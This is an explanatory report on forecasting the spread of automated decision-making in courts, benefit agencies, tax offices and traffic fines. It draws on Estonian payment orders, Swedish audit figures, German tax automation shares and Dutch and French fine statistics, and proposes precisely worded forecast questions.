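# Forecasting the spread of automated adjudication in small claims and administrative disputes

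## Define what is being forecast

Automated adjudication is the use of software to make binding decisions about what a person is owed, owes or must do under a set of rules. Adjudication here includes tax assessments and parking fines as well as a judge's ruling on an unpaid invoice. Governments already use computers to issue very large numbers of tax, benefit and traffic decisions. But in small claims, the low-value lawsuits that courts handle under simplified rules, a human still decides disputed cases almost everywhere.

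A forecast of the spread of automated adjudication is the probability of a stated event by a stated date, such as a 10% chance that some court will take a particular action before 2031. The event must be defined clearly enough that people who disagreed beforehand can agree afterwards on whether it happened. Most talk of "robot judges" would be too vague, because it doesn't specify what the system does or whether a person could have stopped it.

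### Four settings

The decisions fall into four settings, which differ enough that a forecast for one tells you little about the others.

The first example is an agency decision. A woman who receives housing benefit starts a part-time job. Her employer reports the wages to the tax office, the benefit agency's computer receives the figure, and she gets a letter saying her payment will drop next month. Nobody at the agency has looked at her file. If the figure is wrong, it is up to her to appeal.

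Traffic and parking fines are simpler still. A camera photographs a car doing 62 in a 50 zone, software reads the number plate and looks up the registered keeper, and a penalty notice goes out in the post. There are few facts, and a machine measured most of them. Any remaining dispute is usually about who was driving or whether a tree hid the sign.

A contested case is one in which the other side disputes the facts or the law. For example, a tenant sues a landlord for a €900 deposit, the landlord replies that the tenant ruined the carpet, and somebody has to look at photographs and decide whom to believe. Many small claims are never contested, because the defendant does not reply and the claimant wins by default.

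Online dispute resolution means settling a dispute through a website or app. Courts run some of these systems, and companies and arbitration bodies run others. For example, a buyer on an online marketplace complains that a phone arrived with a cracked screen, the seller says it was intact when shipped, and the marketplace takes the refund out of the seller's balance. No court is involved, and the decision binds the seller because the marketplace holds the money.

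The four should be forecast separately. A forecast about "automated adjudication" in general would mostly be about tax letters and speeding fines, because there are so many of them, and it could come true without any judge changing how they work.

### The ladder of automation

Within each setting, software can do more or less of the deciding. The deposit dispute makes the steps easy to see.

The lowest level of automation is decision support, in which software summarises the evidence, such as messages between a tenant and landlord, finds similar past rulings and perhaps recommends an outcome. The judge writes the decision. At the next level, software drafts the whole judgment, including the reasons, and the judge reads it, edits it where necessary and signs it. A fully automated decision takes effect without any person having decided the case, though the losing side may still be able to appeal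 to a person. At the highest level, software also decides the appeal.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a decision drafted by software and a fully automated one. If a judge signs 300 drafts in a morning, the judge has formally decided every case but probably hasn't considered each one. A question writer can use a formal test (whether the rules require a named person to approve each decision before it takes effect) or a substantive one (whether that person really considered the case). The substantive test is closer to what people care about, but outsiders can seldom check it, so the formal test is better for resolving questions. Under the formal test, however, a question could resolve "no" even if a country had automated its courts in all but name. Forecasters can detect this by separately tracking how often reviewers change the drafts.

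Default judgments pose a less obvious problem. If a debtor ignores a claim and the law then requires judgment for the creditor, neither the software that issues the order nor the clerk who oversees it has judged the dispute. Such an order can count as fully automated under the definition above, but it is very different from a machine deciding a contested case.

### Three kinds of software

News reports tend to call any software that makes decisions "AI", even though such software can work in fundamentally different ways. A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote, such as an income limit, to recorded data. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with access can trace which condition produced it. The system makes mistakes when the conditions misstate the law or the data are bad.

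A machine-learning model learns patterns from past cases. A benefit agency might use one to score claims by their likelihood of fraud. The score is harder to explain because nobody wrote the rule behind it. If past officials treated some group unfairly, the model can learn to do the same.

A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on text. It can read the tenant's and the landlord's accounts in their own words and write a reasoned decision, as a contested case requires. It can also write fluent reasons that do not fit the evidence.

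A system's place on the ladder doesn't depend on how advanced its software is. A decades-old rule-based program can issue fully automated decisions, while the newest language model is on the lowest rung if it only summarises files. Much of the confusion about Estonia came from confusing the two.

### The Estonian robot judge

In March 2019 Wired reported on an Estonian plan for an artificial judge. According to *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, a summary of the Wired article on the legal news site Legal Cheek, justice officials had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a system to adjudicate claims of less than €7,000. The system would analyse the documents and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge. This would be a fully automated decision in a small claims court, and the summary mentions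 no exception for contested cases. It describes the project as still in its infancy.

Almost three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (16 February 2022). It wrote that there had not been "that kind of project or even an ambition" in the public sector. The courts had two machine-learning projects under way, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove names from published judgments.

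The denial goes a little too far. The same notice sets out a plan to automate the national payment order procedure, which officials thought could become "autonomous or automatized" in the future. A payment order is an order to pay that a court issues, usually without a hearing, unless the debtor objects. Kalamees and Sein (2020) examined whether it would be acceptable to delegate the procedure fully to computers, including artificial intelligence, "as it has been suggested to do in Estonia". So there was some ambition to automate, but it concerned undisputed debts, and the software that already ran much of the procedure generated documents and tracked deadlines.

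The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*, the EU's guide to national procedures, sets out the steps. A creditor files an electronic petition for up to €8,000, including interest and other side claims. The petition briefly describes the claim and the evidence the creditor could produce, but the creditor does not have to attach any of it. The court then sends the debtor a proposal for payment. The debtor has 15 days to object, or 30 if the proposal went abroad, and does not have to give reasons. An objection moves the claim into ordinary court proceedings, unless the creditor has asked to end the case if the debtor objects. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues the order. After that, the debtor can appeal only on narrow grounds, for example that the proposal arrived too late through no fault of their own or that the claim is clearly unfounded.

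One department of one county court handles these petitions for the whole country. In 2022 the ministry estimated that they made up around half of all civil cases. Court officials ran the procedure, while the computer system generated and sent all the documents, none of which needed a signature. *Estonia* (2026), a country profile by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes much the same arrangement as of March 2026. It classes the procedure as semi-automated, with algorithms preparing the orders and staff deciding matters such as whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the debtor properly received the papers. Once issued, the order has the force of a judgment.

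### Judges stop the machine

The courts and the payment order department then agreed to stop using that arrangement for consumer credit claims, a large group of debts, for the time being, according to *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* from ERR News, the public broadcaster's English service. "We're just creating more debtors," said Kai Härmand, who headed the civil division of Harju District Court. Härmand explained that in a consumer credit dispute the court must check whether the lender lent responsibly, which it can't do in a procedure without evidence.

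Kalamees and Sein had pointed out in 2020 that sellers could easily avoid scrutiny of unfair contract terms, since the court did not have to ask for evidence. An analysis from the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026) recounts an earlier finding that the procedure's rules could not be reconciled with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice without amending the code, and notes that no significant amendment followed. A 2023 judgment of Estonia's Supreme Court forced the issue. According to minutes published by the Riigikogu (2026), Estonia's parliament, Chief Justice Villu Kõve told a hearing on 4 May 2026 that the judgment requires courts to assess responsible lending in every type of proceeding, including payment orders. But court officials handle payment orders, and the law does not allow them to judge the substance of a case. Kõve called this a systemic contradiction.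 The procedure had been easy to automate because no one examined the merits, and that was no longer lawful.

The effect shows up in the court statistics. Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025*, the official yearly count, reports 31,120 payment order matters, 34.3% fewer than the year before. That implies a drop of about 16,200 from roughly 47,400 in 2024. Other civil matters rose by 6.5%, or roughly 2,300, to 37,538. Teaching slides from the University of Tartu (2026) also show consumer credit court cases rising from 4,673 to 6,031. So some of the missing claims came back as ordinary lawsuits, but far from all of them, at least within the year. The statistics don't show whether lenders were waiting for a new law or had given up on the debts. In ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, someone from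 the debt collection industry warned of a tenfold increase in workload.

The 34.3% figure probably understates what happened, because it counts the petitions courts received rather than the orders they issued. Kõve told the hearing that thousands of claims had gone unprocessed in 2025. The head of the collection company Julianus Inkasso estimated that the changes then before parliament would affect 25,000 to 30,000 claims a year, more than half of the 2024 total.

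Those changes were a compromise that let lenders use payment orders for consumer credit again, but only for the principal plus interest and late charges at statutory rates. Lenders' representatives also attacked the bill's provisions on electronic processing and artificial intelligence. A Swedbank lawyer objected that a minister, not parliament, would set the criteria, and a board member of the creditors' association argued that AI was not mature enough to decide whether a loan was responsible. In June the Riigikogu passed the bill by 56 votes to eight. Its summary of the act covers court administration, fees and simpler hearings but omits payment orders, so any forecast that depends on the AI provisions needs to be checked against the published act.

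### One country, three answers

In the spring of 2019, three people could each have written a forecasting question about AI judges in Estonia that would resolve at the end of 2025.

The first question, suggested by the headlines, is whether an AI system will decide small claims in Estonia in place of a judge. It resolves "no". The ministry disowned the project, and as of March 2026 the Blavatnik School found Estonian courts using AI mainly for transcription and translation, with some growth in decision support. The courts' development plan to 2030 leaves final responsibility with judges.

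The second question, which does not use the word AI, is whether Estonian courts will issue binding payment orders that a computer generates, with no judge assessing each claim. It resolves "yes", and the ministry's 2022 notice would have been enough to settle it. If the wording were "no person" instead of "no judge", the resolution would be open to dispute, because staff check jurisdiction and service, and somebody could fairly ask whether that amounts to deciding the case. Under the definition of a fully automated decision, the better answer is probably still "yes", since nobody weighs whether the debt is owed, but a good question is worded so that its resolution is not in doubt.

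The third question is about growth. Will more payment order matters reach Estonian courts in 2025 than in 2024? "No", by a wide margin.

A forecaster who trusted the headline would have got the first question wrong, and one who had learned to distrust headlines might have got the second wrong. Neither was likely to predict the fall, because the public debate was about whether machines would replace judges, not about the consumer-protection duty that mattered.

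Whether a forecast question covers contested claims can change its answer, as Latvia shows. The Latvian parliament's *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (Saeima, 2026) announced amendments, in force from 1 July 2026, that let a court adopt decisions automatically, with no judge assessing each case. The law covers simple debts of up to €15,000 that the debtor has not disputed within the 30 days allowed for objections. A question on whether any EU country will allow courts to decide claims without a judge therefore resolved "yes" in the summer of 2026. The Latvian law would not count if the question asked about contested claims.

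### Base rates and leading indicators

The wording of a question also determines which past cases are relevant. A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and the reference class is the set of cases you count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the press had reported 20 plans for AI judges and two had led to a working court within five years. The base rate would be 10%, a sensible starting point for the first Estonian question. It would be a poor one for the second, which is about a different event and whose natural reference class is countries that already run payment orders electronically. If half of those countries had gone on to automate the issuing of orders, the starting point would be 50%.

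A reference class should also include schemes that shrank or stopped. Anyone who counted only launches would classify Estonia as a success and miss that its filings fell by a third in a year.

Base rates describe the past, so to spot when the future may differ, forecasters look for a leading indicator, something observable that tends to change before adoption does. Latvia's parliament voted on 21 May 2026 and the law took effect on 1 July, so anyone watching the vote had about six weeks' notice, and more if they had followed the bill. In Estonia, the Supreme Court's 2023 judgment was an early sign of the drop in 2025, roughly two years ahead.

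Draft laws are useful but imperfect indicators. Estonia has been considering a change to its Administrative Procedure Act, which governs agency decisions. According to *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, an Estonian legal opinion on the bill, the change would let agencies automate any decision within their powers, including discretionary ones, without a separate law expressly allowing a computer to make that kind of decision. Agencies might not use this permission. Agencies also sometimes automate decisions before a law permits it. At the May hearing, the member of parliament Helir-Valdor Seeder complained that machines were already replacing people in administrative decisions, although no such law had passed.

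### A checklist and four questions

A question about automated adjudication is ready to forecast when its text answers the following.

1. Which setting is it about, and in which countries?
2. Is the case contested? For agency decisions, where there is often no opponent yet, the nearest equivalent is whether the decision takes judgement about evidence or only a comparison of recorded numbers.
3. Who decides before the decision takes effect? "AI" and "robot" do not answer this. "No person is required to approve it" does.
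4. Does it ask for a share or a first instance? One pilot anywhere can settle a first-instance question, so it needs a minimum number of cases to keep out publicity stunts. A share needs a total to divide by, and agencies do not always publish one.
5. By what date? A law in force on that date is not the same as a decision issued by then.
6. Which source settles it, and what happens if no source appears?

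The four questions below follow the checklist and run to 31 December 2030. The three public ones cover members of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries that includes Estonia and Latvia but not China. An official report, court statistic or audit published by 30 June 2031 settles each question, though the arbitration body's own report is enough for the platform question. If nothing has appeared by then, the answer is "no". A decision counts as fully automated if the rules do not require a named person to approve it before it takes effect, even if it is later appealed to a person.

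- Agency question: Will a national benefits agency in any OECD country report that, in some calendar year up to 2030, at least one in ten of its first decisions on new disability benefit claims were fully automated? Disability claims turn on medical evidence, so automating them means more than checking an income limit.
- Fines question: Will a public authority in any OECD country reject at least 1,000 drivers' challenges to traffic or parking fines in a single calendar year by fully automated decision? Issuing the fine does not count, and neither does cancelling one.
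- Small claims question: Will the courts of any OECD country issue at least 100 fully automated judgments in contested small claims? The defendant must have filed a defence that disputes the facts or the law. Payment orders of the Estonian and Latvian kind do not qualify, because an objection takes the claim out of the automated procedure.
- Platform question: Will an arbitration body that handled at least 1,000 cases in 2025 report having issued at least 1,000 fully automated awards in contested disputes in a single calendar year? The awards must be ones that a court could enforce, which rules out a marketplace refunding a buyer for a cracked phone.

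## Count the decisions agencies already automate

A forecast for the agency question, which concerns disability claims, has to start from what agencies have already automated. Few governments publish a total, but the Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) did in 2020. *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) gives the main figures in English, and *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020) gives the full account in Swedish. Thirteen agencies made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Of these, 137 million went through a process that could end in an automated decision, and 121 million (82% of the total) were fully automated.

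Nobody had a list of such systems, so the auditors built one. They began with about 70 agencies that handle many cases, read their annual reports, websites and budget documents, and picked 20 to ask directly. Fourteen of those automated decisions, and all but the National Archives filled in the questionnaire. The agencies do not normally add up their decisions, so the 148 million is an estimate. The survey also leaves out municipalities, which run social assistance in Sweden.

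The 82% therefore describes agencies that automate, and it would be too high for Swedish government as a whole. It is also an average over cases. The 13 agencies ran 112 automated processes, which automated from under 20% to all of their decisions, and the average over processes was 69%. Riksrevisionen concludes from this that officials decide nearly a third of all cases, but by its own totals they decided 16 million out of 137 million, or about 12%. The gap probably arises because the 69% gives a process with a few thousand cases the same weight as one with millions.

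The Social Insurance Agency, the Tax Agency and the Transport Agency issued 80% of the 121 million automated decisions. The auditors examined one process at each. The Tax Agency made 6.7 million decisions on personal income tax and automated 89.7% of them. The Social Insurance Agency made 3.3 million decisions on parental benefit and the Transport Agency made 353,000 on learner's permits, and each automated 56%. These three processes produced about 8 million automated decisions, so nearly three-quarters of the 121 million came from the agencies' other processes. The oldest processes generally handle the most decisions.

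### One decision, step by step

For example, suppose a father in Gothenburg wants parental benefit for a week at home with his daughter.

A parent claiming Swedish parental benefit applies online, as 99% of applicants did in 2019, and the form blocks some mistakes before the parent can submit it. The system then checks whether Swedish social insurance covers the parent, what the parent earns, whether the parent has a right to benefit for this child, and whether the parent already receives another benefit for the same days. If the application passes every check, the system grants the benefit. In 2019, a fully automated decision took 3.1 days on average, compared with 8.3 days for all parental benefit cases.

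If a parent's claim fails a check, the case goes to an official, for example when it is unclear whether the parent is insured in Sweden or when the claim includes days that both parents take at once. The official can decide the whole case by hand, or settle only the point that stopped it and return it to the software, which reruns the checks and issues the decision. The auditors' definition of a fully automated decision excludes the second kind, since an official has looked at the case. The formal test for the four forecast questions might count it, because nobody has to approve the result. Any question about the automated share should say whether to count these cases.

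The system cannot turn the father down, even in part. If he does not qualify, an official writes the refusal.

Finland's benefits agency, Kela, tells people in each automated decision that a machine made it, where to get more information and how to appeal. In Sweden, only seven of the 13 agencies told people that they automated decisions. An applicant who objects will usually reach a person. Norway's welfare agency, Nav, gives applicants the right to have a case worker assess the application. In Swedish income tax, a reconsidered decision must name the official who made it, and Tax Agency staff told the auditors that this stops them automating reconsiderations that software could handle.

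### What the register checks miss

If the father worked on two of the days he claimed, the system has no check that would catch it. In 2016 the Social Insurance Agency drew 1,000 parental benefit cases at random and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days it had paid for. Some applicants had made honest mistakes and others had not. Staff at all three agencies said they had found no programming errors in the processes the auditors examined, but many payments could still be wrong, because a correct rule applied to a false statement gives a wrong answer.

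The auditors mainly criticized the agencies for hardly checking their automated decisions. Six years after automating parental benefit, the Social Insurance Agency still had no permanent random or risk-based checks of those decisions. In mid-2020 it also removed automated decisions from its regular sampling of payments, and by October it had not started the targeted checks meant to replace them. The Tax Agency did random checks to estimate how much tax goes uncollected, but left out returns that people had approved without changes. The Transport Agency sampled automated permits until 2018, then stopped because it had never found an error.

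At the Social Insurance Agency, officials handling a case the system has flagged are supposed to deal only with the flagged point. If they suspect another error, they are expected to leave it and trust the system's checks.

Twelve of the 13 agencies had at some point found wrong decisions in their automated processes. Most said they had caught them through their own follow-up, but nearly as many said that members of the public had contacted them or that an official had noticed. Sweden therefore has no reliable error rate for automated decisions, and a forecaster should not treat a lack of reported errors as evidence of accuracy.

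The savings are easier to see, at least for parental benefit, where the cost per decision fell from 269 to 197 kronor after automation. The Tax Agency's costs for personal returns halved between 2012 and 2019, but it had automated that process in the 1980s, and the auditors attributed the fall to changes in internal accounting and to moving staff to company tax.

### Machines rarely refuse, but they do stop payments

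In the two Swedish benefit and permit processes, software grants applications and people refuse them, but this may not be a general rule. The learner's permit system grants applications and dismisses incomplete ones, but it does not refuse anyone on the merits. Part of the reason was that, before the law changed in 2018, the Transport Agency believed it had no authority to automate refusals.

Other countries fit this count less well. Nav's page, updated in March 2024, gives no numbers, but it lists child benefit, child maintenance, unemployment benefit, retirement pensions, parental benefit and care benefit as areas where the agency decides some applications without a person. When an applicant does not qualify, the system "will sometimes deny your application, entirely or partly", and in other cases it alerts a case worker.

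Kela published a more detailed list, last changed in October 2026, with 27 entries. Nine award something, such as child benefit or a maternity grant, and four adjust an amount. Eight end or correct a payment, for instance when unemployment allowance reaches its maximum period. One proposes to recover student aid from people who earned too much, and two are outright refusals. The remaining three, such as decisions on the European health insurance card, aren't clearly for or against the claimant.

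The list has 13 kinds of decision that award or adjust and 11 that stop, claw back or refuse. The number of decisions of each kind is unknown, so awards could still far outnumber the rest. But the claim that automation mostly helps the recipient holds only for new applications, because agencies are willing to let software end payments that people already receive.

Both refusals concern social assistance, the last-resort benefit. One applies when the applicant has not sent in bank statements and nothing else in the case prevents automated processing. The software only has to check whether a document has arrived, not judge whether the person is poor. The other applies to bills that basic social assistance does not cover.

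For student aid, Kela can also send out a proposed decision automatically, and it becomes final if the student does not ask for a review. Estonian and Latvian payment orders similarly treat silence as agreement.

### German tax returns

Germany publishes a yearly figure, the *Autofallquote*, that works well for tracking the growth of automated decisions. It is the share of income tax assessments that tax offices issue without an official working on the case. A risk management system screens each return, and the assessment goes out unless the system flags the return for an official.

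Baden-Württemberg processed 18% of income tax returns fully automatically in 2025 without using AI, according to the finance ministry's reply in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026). Late that year, members of the state parliament had understood the finance minister to have said that AI was processing those returns. Officials used AI only for research and tasks such as summarising or translating public information.

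The national figures come from *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the federal government's answer to questions in parliament. Berlin's longer series comes from *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, 2025), published by the city's finance department. The table shows both alongside the Swedish shares from the audit.

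| Year | Sweden | Germany | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 86.9% | | |
| 2016 | | | 4.4% |
| 2017 | | | 7.5% |
| 2018 | 88.4% | | 11.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | | 12.4% |
| 2020 | | | 14.8% |
| 2021 | | | 17.3% |
| 2022 | | 12.9% | 20.2% |
| 2023 | | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| 2024 | | 16.7% | 25.3% |

Sources differ on the national numbers. The Bund der Steuerzahler, a taxpayers' association, gives 20.5% for 2023 and almost 22% for 2024. Its figures cover returns for a single tax year, which may explain part of the difference. The osna.fm news report *Tax Return Processing Delays Rise in Germany, Prompting Calls for Judicial Reform* gives nearly 23% for 2025, apparently continuing the association's series. Both series are rising, but a question with a 20% threshold could resolve either way if it does not name its source.

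The gap between Sweden and Germany is more striking, at roughly 90% against 17% for the same kind of decision. Who supplies the facts explains this gap better than paper filing does, since Germans filed 81.1% of their income tax returns electronically in 2024. The Swedish Tax Agency collects as much information as it can from employers, banks and lenders, fills in the return and sends it to taxpayers, many of whom simply approve it.

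The German figures show the same pattern. Thuringia's tax offices fully automated about 38% of employees' assessments in 2025, but only 12% of those for business owners, the self-employed, farmers and landlords. Employers report their employees' wages, but no one else reports a self-employed person's expenses. Within Berlin, the 2024 share ranged from 19.8% in Zehlendorf to 32.9% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf, excluding a new office for international cases at 0.3%. Differences in how people earn their money probably account for much of that range, though the finance department does not explain it.

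New tax laws also hold the share down. The Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen lists more than 20 passed since 2016 that added manual checks, at least for a time, including one on a special write-off for new rental housing. Programmers often automate the new rules later, but in the meantime they are maintaining the system instead of extending it. The department does not measure how much any one law reduces automation.

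### How fast the share grows

Berlin's share rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points a year from 2016 to 2024, with annual gains ranging from 1.1 to 4.0 points. Germany as a whole gained 1.9 points a year over the two years for which there are national figures. At that pace, the national share would rise from 16.7% in 2024 to about 28% in 2030. If it instead kept growing by about 14% a year, it would reach 36%. The lower number is the safer starting point because Berlin's gains have been closer to a steady number of points than to a steady percentage.

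The automated share of Swedish parental benefit decisions rose much faster, from 28% in 2014, the first year of automation, to 56% in 2019. For learner's permits, the share was already above 50% in 2012, and the auditors described it as roughly constant after 2014. The head of the driving licence department wanted to automate more types of case but did not have the resources, and the department had already met its target of automating half of decisions. The share for Swedish income tax was rising by less than a percentage point a year by then and had little room left to grow.

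The automated share of decisions can rise quickly once an agency decides to automate a process, then level off when the agency runs out of cases that registers can settle or money for reprogramming. This share is a better guide than the number of automated decisions, because the total number of decisions also changes. Decisions on parental benefit, for example, rose from 2.6 million to 3.3 million between 2014 and 2019, partly because parents changed how they applied.

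Of the 112 Swedish processes, four date from the 1970s, three from the 1980s, six from the 1990s, 50 from the 2000s and 47 from the 2010s, and two have no date. Agencies did not automate new processes any faster in the 2010s than in the 2000s, despite a decade of improving software. Across 13 agencies, 47 in ten years is about one new process per agency every three years. That is a usable base rate for a question such as "Will this agency automate another type of decision by 2030?", but it is only an average, and three agencies own 46 of the 112 processes.

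The rate is also slightly too low, because the survey counted systems running in 2019 and missed any that agencies had shut down. The auditors mention one such case, at the Environmental Protection Agency. Nearly all the agencies planned to automate more. The main obstacles they cited were rules that were too complex or did not allow automation, old computer systems, and types of case too rare to be worth the effort.

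### Discretion and language models

The 82% figure is almost irrelevant to disability claims. Agencies automated the easy decisions first, so the decisions people still make are the ones this kind of software handles badly. Kela automates only where the issues are "completely indisputable", and neither its list nor Nav's includes awarding a disability benefit. The starting point for the agency question is therefore much closer to zero than to 82%.

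Medical evidence can make decisions hard to automate, as applications for learner's permits show. The system flags some health declarations for an official to review even though the diagnosis mentioned is no reason to refuse a permit. The agency could fix that by expanding its list of harmless diagnoses, but it could not write a similar list to decide whether a person's back pain prevents them from working.

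The count also doesn't show what a language model could do, because agencies automated all these decisions with rules. Six of the 13 Swedish agencies used some form of AI in 2019, but only three used it in an automated process, to sort incoming information or pick out cases for an official. Kela still rules out machine learning for automated decisions. One Swedish agency used profiling, the automated assessment of personal characteristics, partly to make decisions, but it too relied on programmed conditions.

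The Swedish Social Insurance Agency has since gone further. In a report to the government, the agency (Försäkringskassan, 2025) described AI tools already in use that read scanned forms and pick out relevant information from medical certificates in sickness and disability cases. It also made limited use of machine learning to build risk profiles, and has suspended one fraud-risk model. All of these tools are decision support. The agency said that limited computing power, legal uncertainty and poor data had held back wider use, and that it had struggled to estimate the benefits.

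The form reader matters because it turns documents into data that a rule-based system can use. In 2019, the Swedish Tax Agency used the equivalent of 340 full-time staff, out of roughly 900 to 1,100 working on personal income tax, to handle incomplete or inconsistent returns and taxpayers' free-text notes. Its software already sorted the notes from online returns by subject, but an official still read every one. If a language model could reliably turn those notes into entries that the existing rules can use, the automated share would rise without the model deciding any cases. The increase would appear in official statistics as rule-based automation, so to know whether agencies are using language models, forecasters would have to find out what software reads the documents.

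## Count automated traffic and parking fines

Handling a traffic fine involves detecting the offence, issuing the penalty and, if the driver objects, deciding the challenge. In countries that use cameras heavily, machines detect most offences and computers issue many of the penalties, though fewer than most drivers would assume from the letters they receive. People still decide the challenges in the Netherlands and France, which publish good records.

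### One speeding fine

Since 1990 the Netherlands has dealt with minor traffic offences, such as driving past a camera at 55 km/h in a town where the limit is 50, under an administrative law, the Wahv, instead of the criminal law. *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (De Wilde and Nauta, 2025), the first full evaluation of that law, describes what happens after such an offence.

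The camera sends its photograph to the CJIB, the government's fine collection agency, where an enforcement officer looks at it and decides whether it shows an offence. If it does, the officer imposes the fine and the computer fills in the amount, which is the same for everyone who commits that offence. Nobody stopped the car, so the fine goes to the holder of the number plate. The letter includes a €9 administration charge but no evidence, though the holder can see the photograph online.

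If the recipient ignores the letter, the fine rises by half after the first reminder and then doubles after the second, reaching three times the original amount. The state eventually collects 93% of fines.

If she objects, the appeal is free. It formally goes to a public prosecutor, but assessors at the CVOM, the prosecution service's central processing office, handle it. She can ask for a hearing, normally by telephone. Showing that her brother was driving won't be enough, because the plate holder remains liable. The prosecutor must cancel the fine if she had already sold the car, if somebody used it against her will and she couldn't reasonably have prevented it, or if she runs a business that had rented it out for no more than three months. If she loses, she can go to a judge.

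This fine is a drafted decision on the ladder of automation because an official approves it before it takes effect. DSP-groep, the research firm that worked on the evaluation, wrote in a briefing for parliament that personal circumstances are considered only on appeal.

Fines that need no photograph also follow this pattern. Every day the Dutch vehicle authority compares the plate register with the insurance register, and an official then decides whether to fine the owner of an uninsured car. In 2015 an appeal court took this process to be fully automated and therefore held that no competent officer had imposed such a fine. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2016 and held that an officer could impose a fine without first looking for special circumstances. Officials therefore kept their role, although the law requires little of them.

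### Fines issued

According to CJIB's annual count, *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2026), the Netherlands issued 7,570,861 Wahv fines in 2025. Of those, 6,981,580 (92%) went to the plate holder and the other 589,281 followed a roadside stop.

The 92% overstates the automated share because it includes fines that begin with an officer noting the plate of a badly parked car. *Meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag*, in the trade magazine Security Management, describes plate fines as going out automatically by camera, which leaves out these cases. De Wilde and Nauta put the share detected by a device at about 75%, and even that includes readings from officers' handheld laser guns.

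France processes its fines at a single centre in Rennes. The *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025) of ANTAI, the agency that runs the centre, describes a similar path from camera message to case file to notice. In 2024, 20.9 million camera files led to 14.1 million first notices. The French government's *Rapport annuel de performances* for 2025 gives 21.8 million files and 15.2 million notices, so about three in ten files did not lead to a notice. The official conversion rate for French-registered vehicles is higher, at 74.5%, because it covers only speed cameras and excludes some files, such as those on emergency vehicles.

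The table gives three years of both series. The 2023 Dutch figures come from Security Management's *Aantal verkeersboetes in 2024 met half miljoen gedaald*, and the 2023 French figure is calculated from the 15.8% fall that ANTAI reports for 2024.

| Year | Dutch fines | Dutch speeding fines | French camera notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8,463,917 | 6,546,450 | about 16.7 million |
| 2024 | 7,913,692 | 5,969,817 | 14.1 million |
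| 2025 | 7,570,861 | 5,494,764 | 15.2 million |

Both countries issued fewer fines in 2025 than in 2023, though neither changed who or what decides them. ANTAI attributes its 2024 fall mainly to trouble keeping cameras running while vandals were still damaging many of them. The answer to a question about the number of automated fines would therefore depend partly on camera maintenance.

Cameras also produce only about a third of the notices that ANTAI sends. In 2025 the rest were mainly 15.9 million parking charges for local authorities and 12.9 million notices that police and other officers entered on electronic devices. In 2024, 13.5 million files from those devices became 12.6 million notices, and typing errors account for most of the difference.

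India involves courts in issuing traffic fines. Its virtual courts, which began in Delhi in 2019, receive traffic cases that the police have recorded electronically. A driver who admits the offence pays online and the case closes, while one who contests it goes to an ordinary court. By the end of 2024 the virtual courts had received roughly 60 million cases, but drivers had paid online in only about one in ten. Developments in India cannot settle the fines question because India is not in the OECD. The question also concerns contested cases, which the virtual courts pass on to ordinary courts.

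### Fines that a person has seen

De Wilde and Nauta report that in 2023 drivers appealed against just over 6% of Dutch fines, that a third of the appeals led to cancellation and that fewer than 1% of fines reached a judge. For 8.46 million fines, those rates give about half a million appeals, some 170,000 cancellations and fewer than 85,000 court cases. Some drivers whose fines were cancelled still paid something, because the prosecutor can replace a cancelled fine with a lower one.

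Because officers at the CJIB check the photographs, a person looks at every fine, though each look may last only a few seconds. If the officers stopped checking, most camera fines would go from detection to payment without anyone considering them.

The check probably survives partly because it takes little labour. About 5.7 million of the 2025 fines began with a device. If an officer needed 20 seconds to check each one, which is only a guess, 16 full-time people could do the work. At a minute each, it would take fewer than 50. The CVOM, which decides the appeals and defends them in court, has about 250 staff. An agency would save more labour by automating the appeals.

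Appeal rates are a poor measure of how often the machines are wrong. Many people pay a small fine without checking it, and some appeals succeed for reasons unrelated to the camera. France publishes even less data. In 2006 drivers challenged 1.5% of its camera fines, according to a member of parliament quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 120757*, and the processing centre was receiving almost 400 challenges a day. In reply to another question in the Assemblée nationale, the government put the rate below 2%. ANTAI now counts 4.9 million online requests a year, but this total can't be used to calculate a challenge rate because it also includes forms naming another driver, which companies must file within 45 days. In a more recent question to the Assemblée nationale, a member asked for five years of figures on misread plates, duplicate fines and cancellations after technical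 errors.

### Half a million appeals

Machines can detect offences faster than people can hear objections. Because it had been short of staff for years, the CVOM stopped offering hearings in August 2022, even to people who asked for one. The appeal court responded by cutting fines by 25% for drivers who had no professional representative. The CVOM began hiring, resumed hearings in October 2023 and has since doubled its staff.

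The backlog then moved to the courts, which accept only an agreed number of cases a year. In June 2025 about 15,000 finished files were waiting at the CVOM. Earlier that year the office had written to many drivers to say that it was cancelling their fines. The cancellation applied to fines of up to €110 in cases that had taken at least 36 weeks to reach the court. De Wilde and Nauta report that the CVOM called this a one-off.

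Much of the material in these appeals suits software. No-win, no-fee firms often file appeals with as many as 15 standard objections, for example that the speed meter had no valid certificate, and the CVOM answers these in a line or two. But its assessors also check whether the fine was justified, even when the driver has not disputed the offence, and they can ask the officer for a further statement. The automation now under way only transfers files from the CVOM's system to the courts'.

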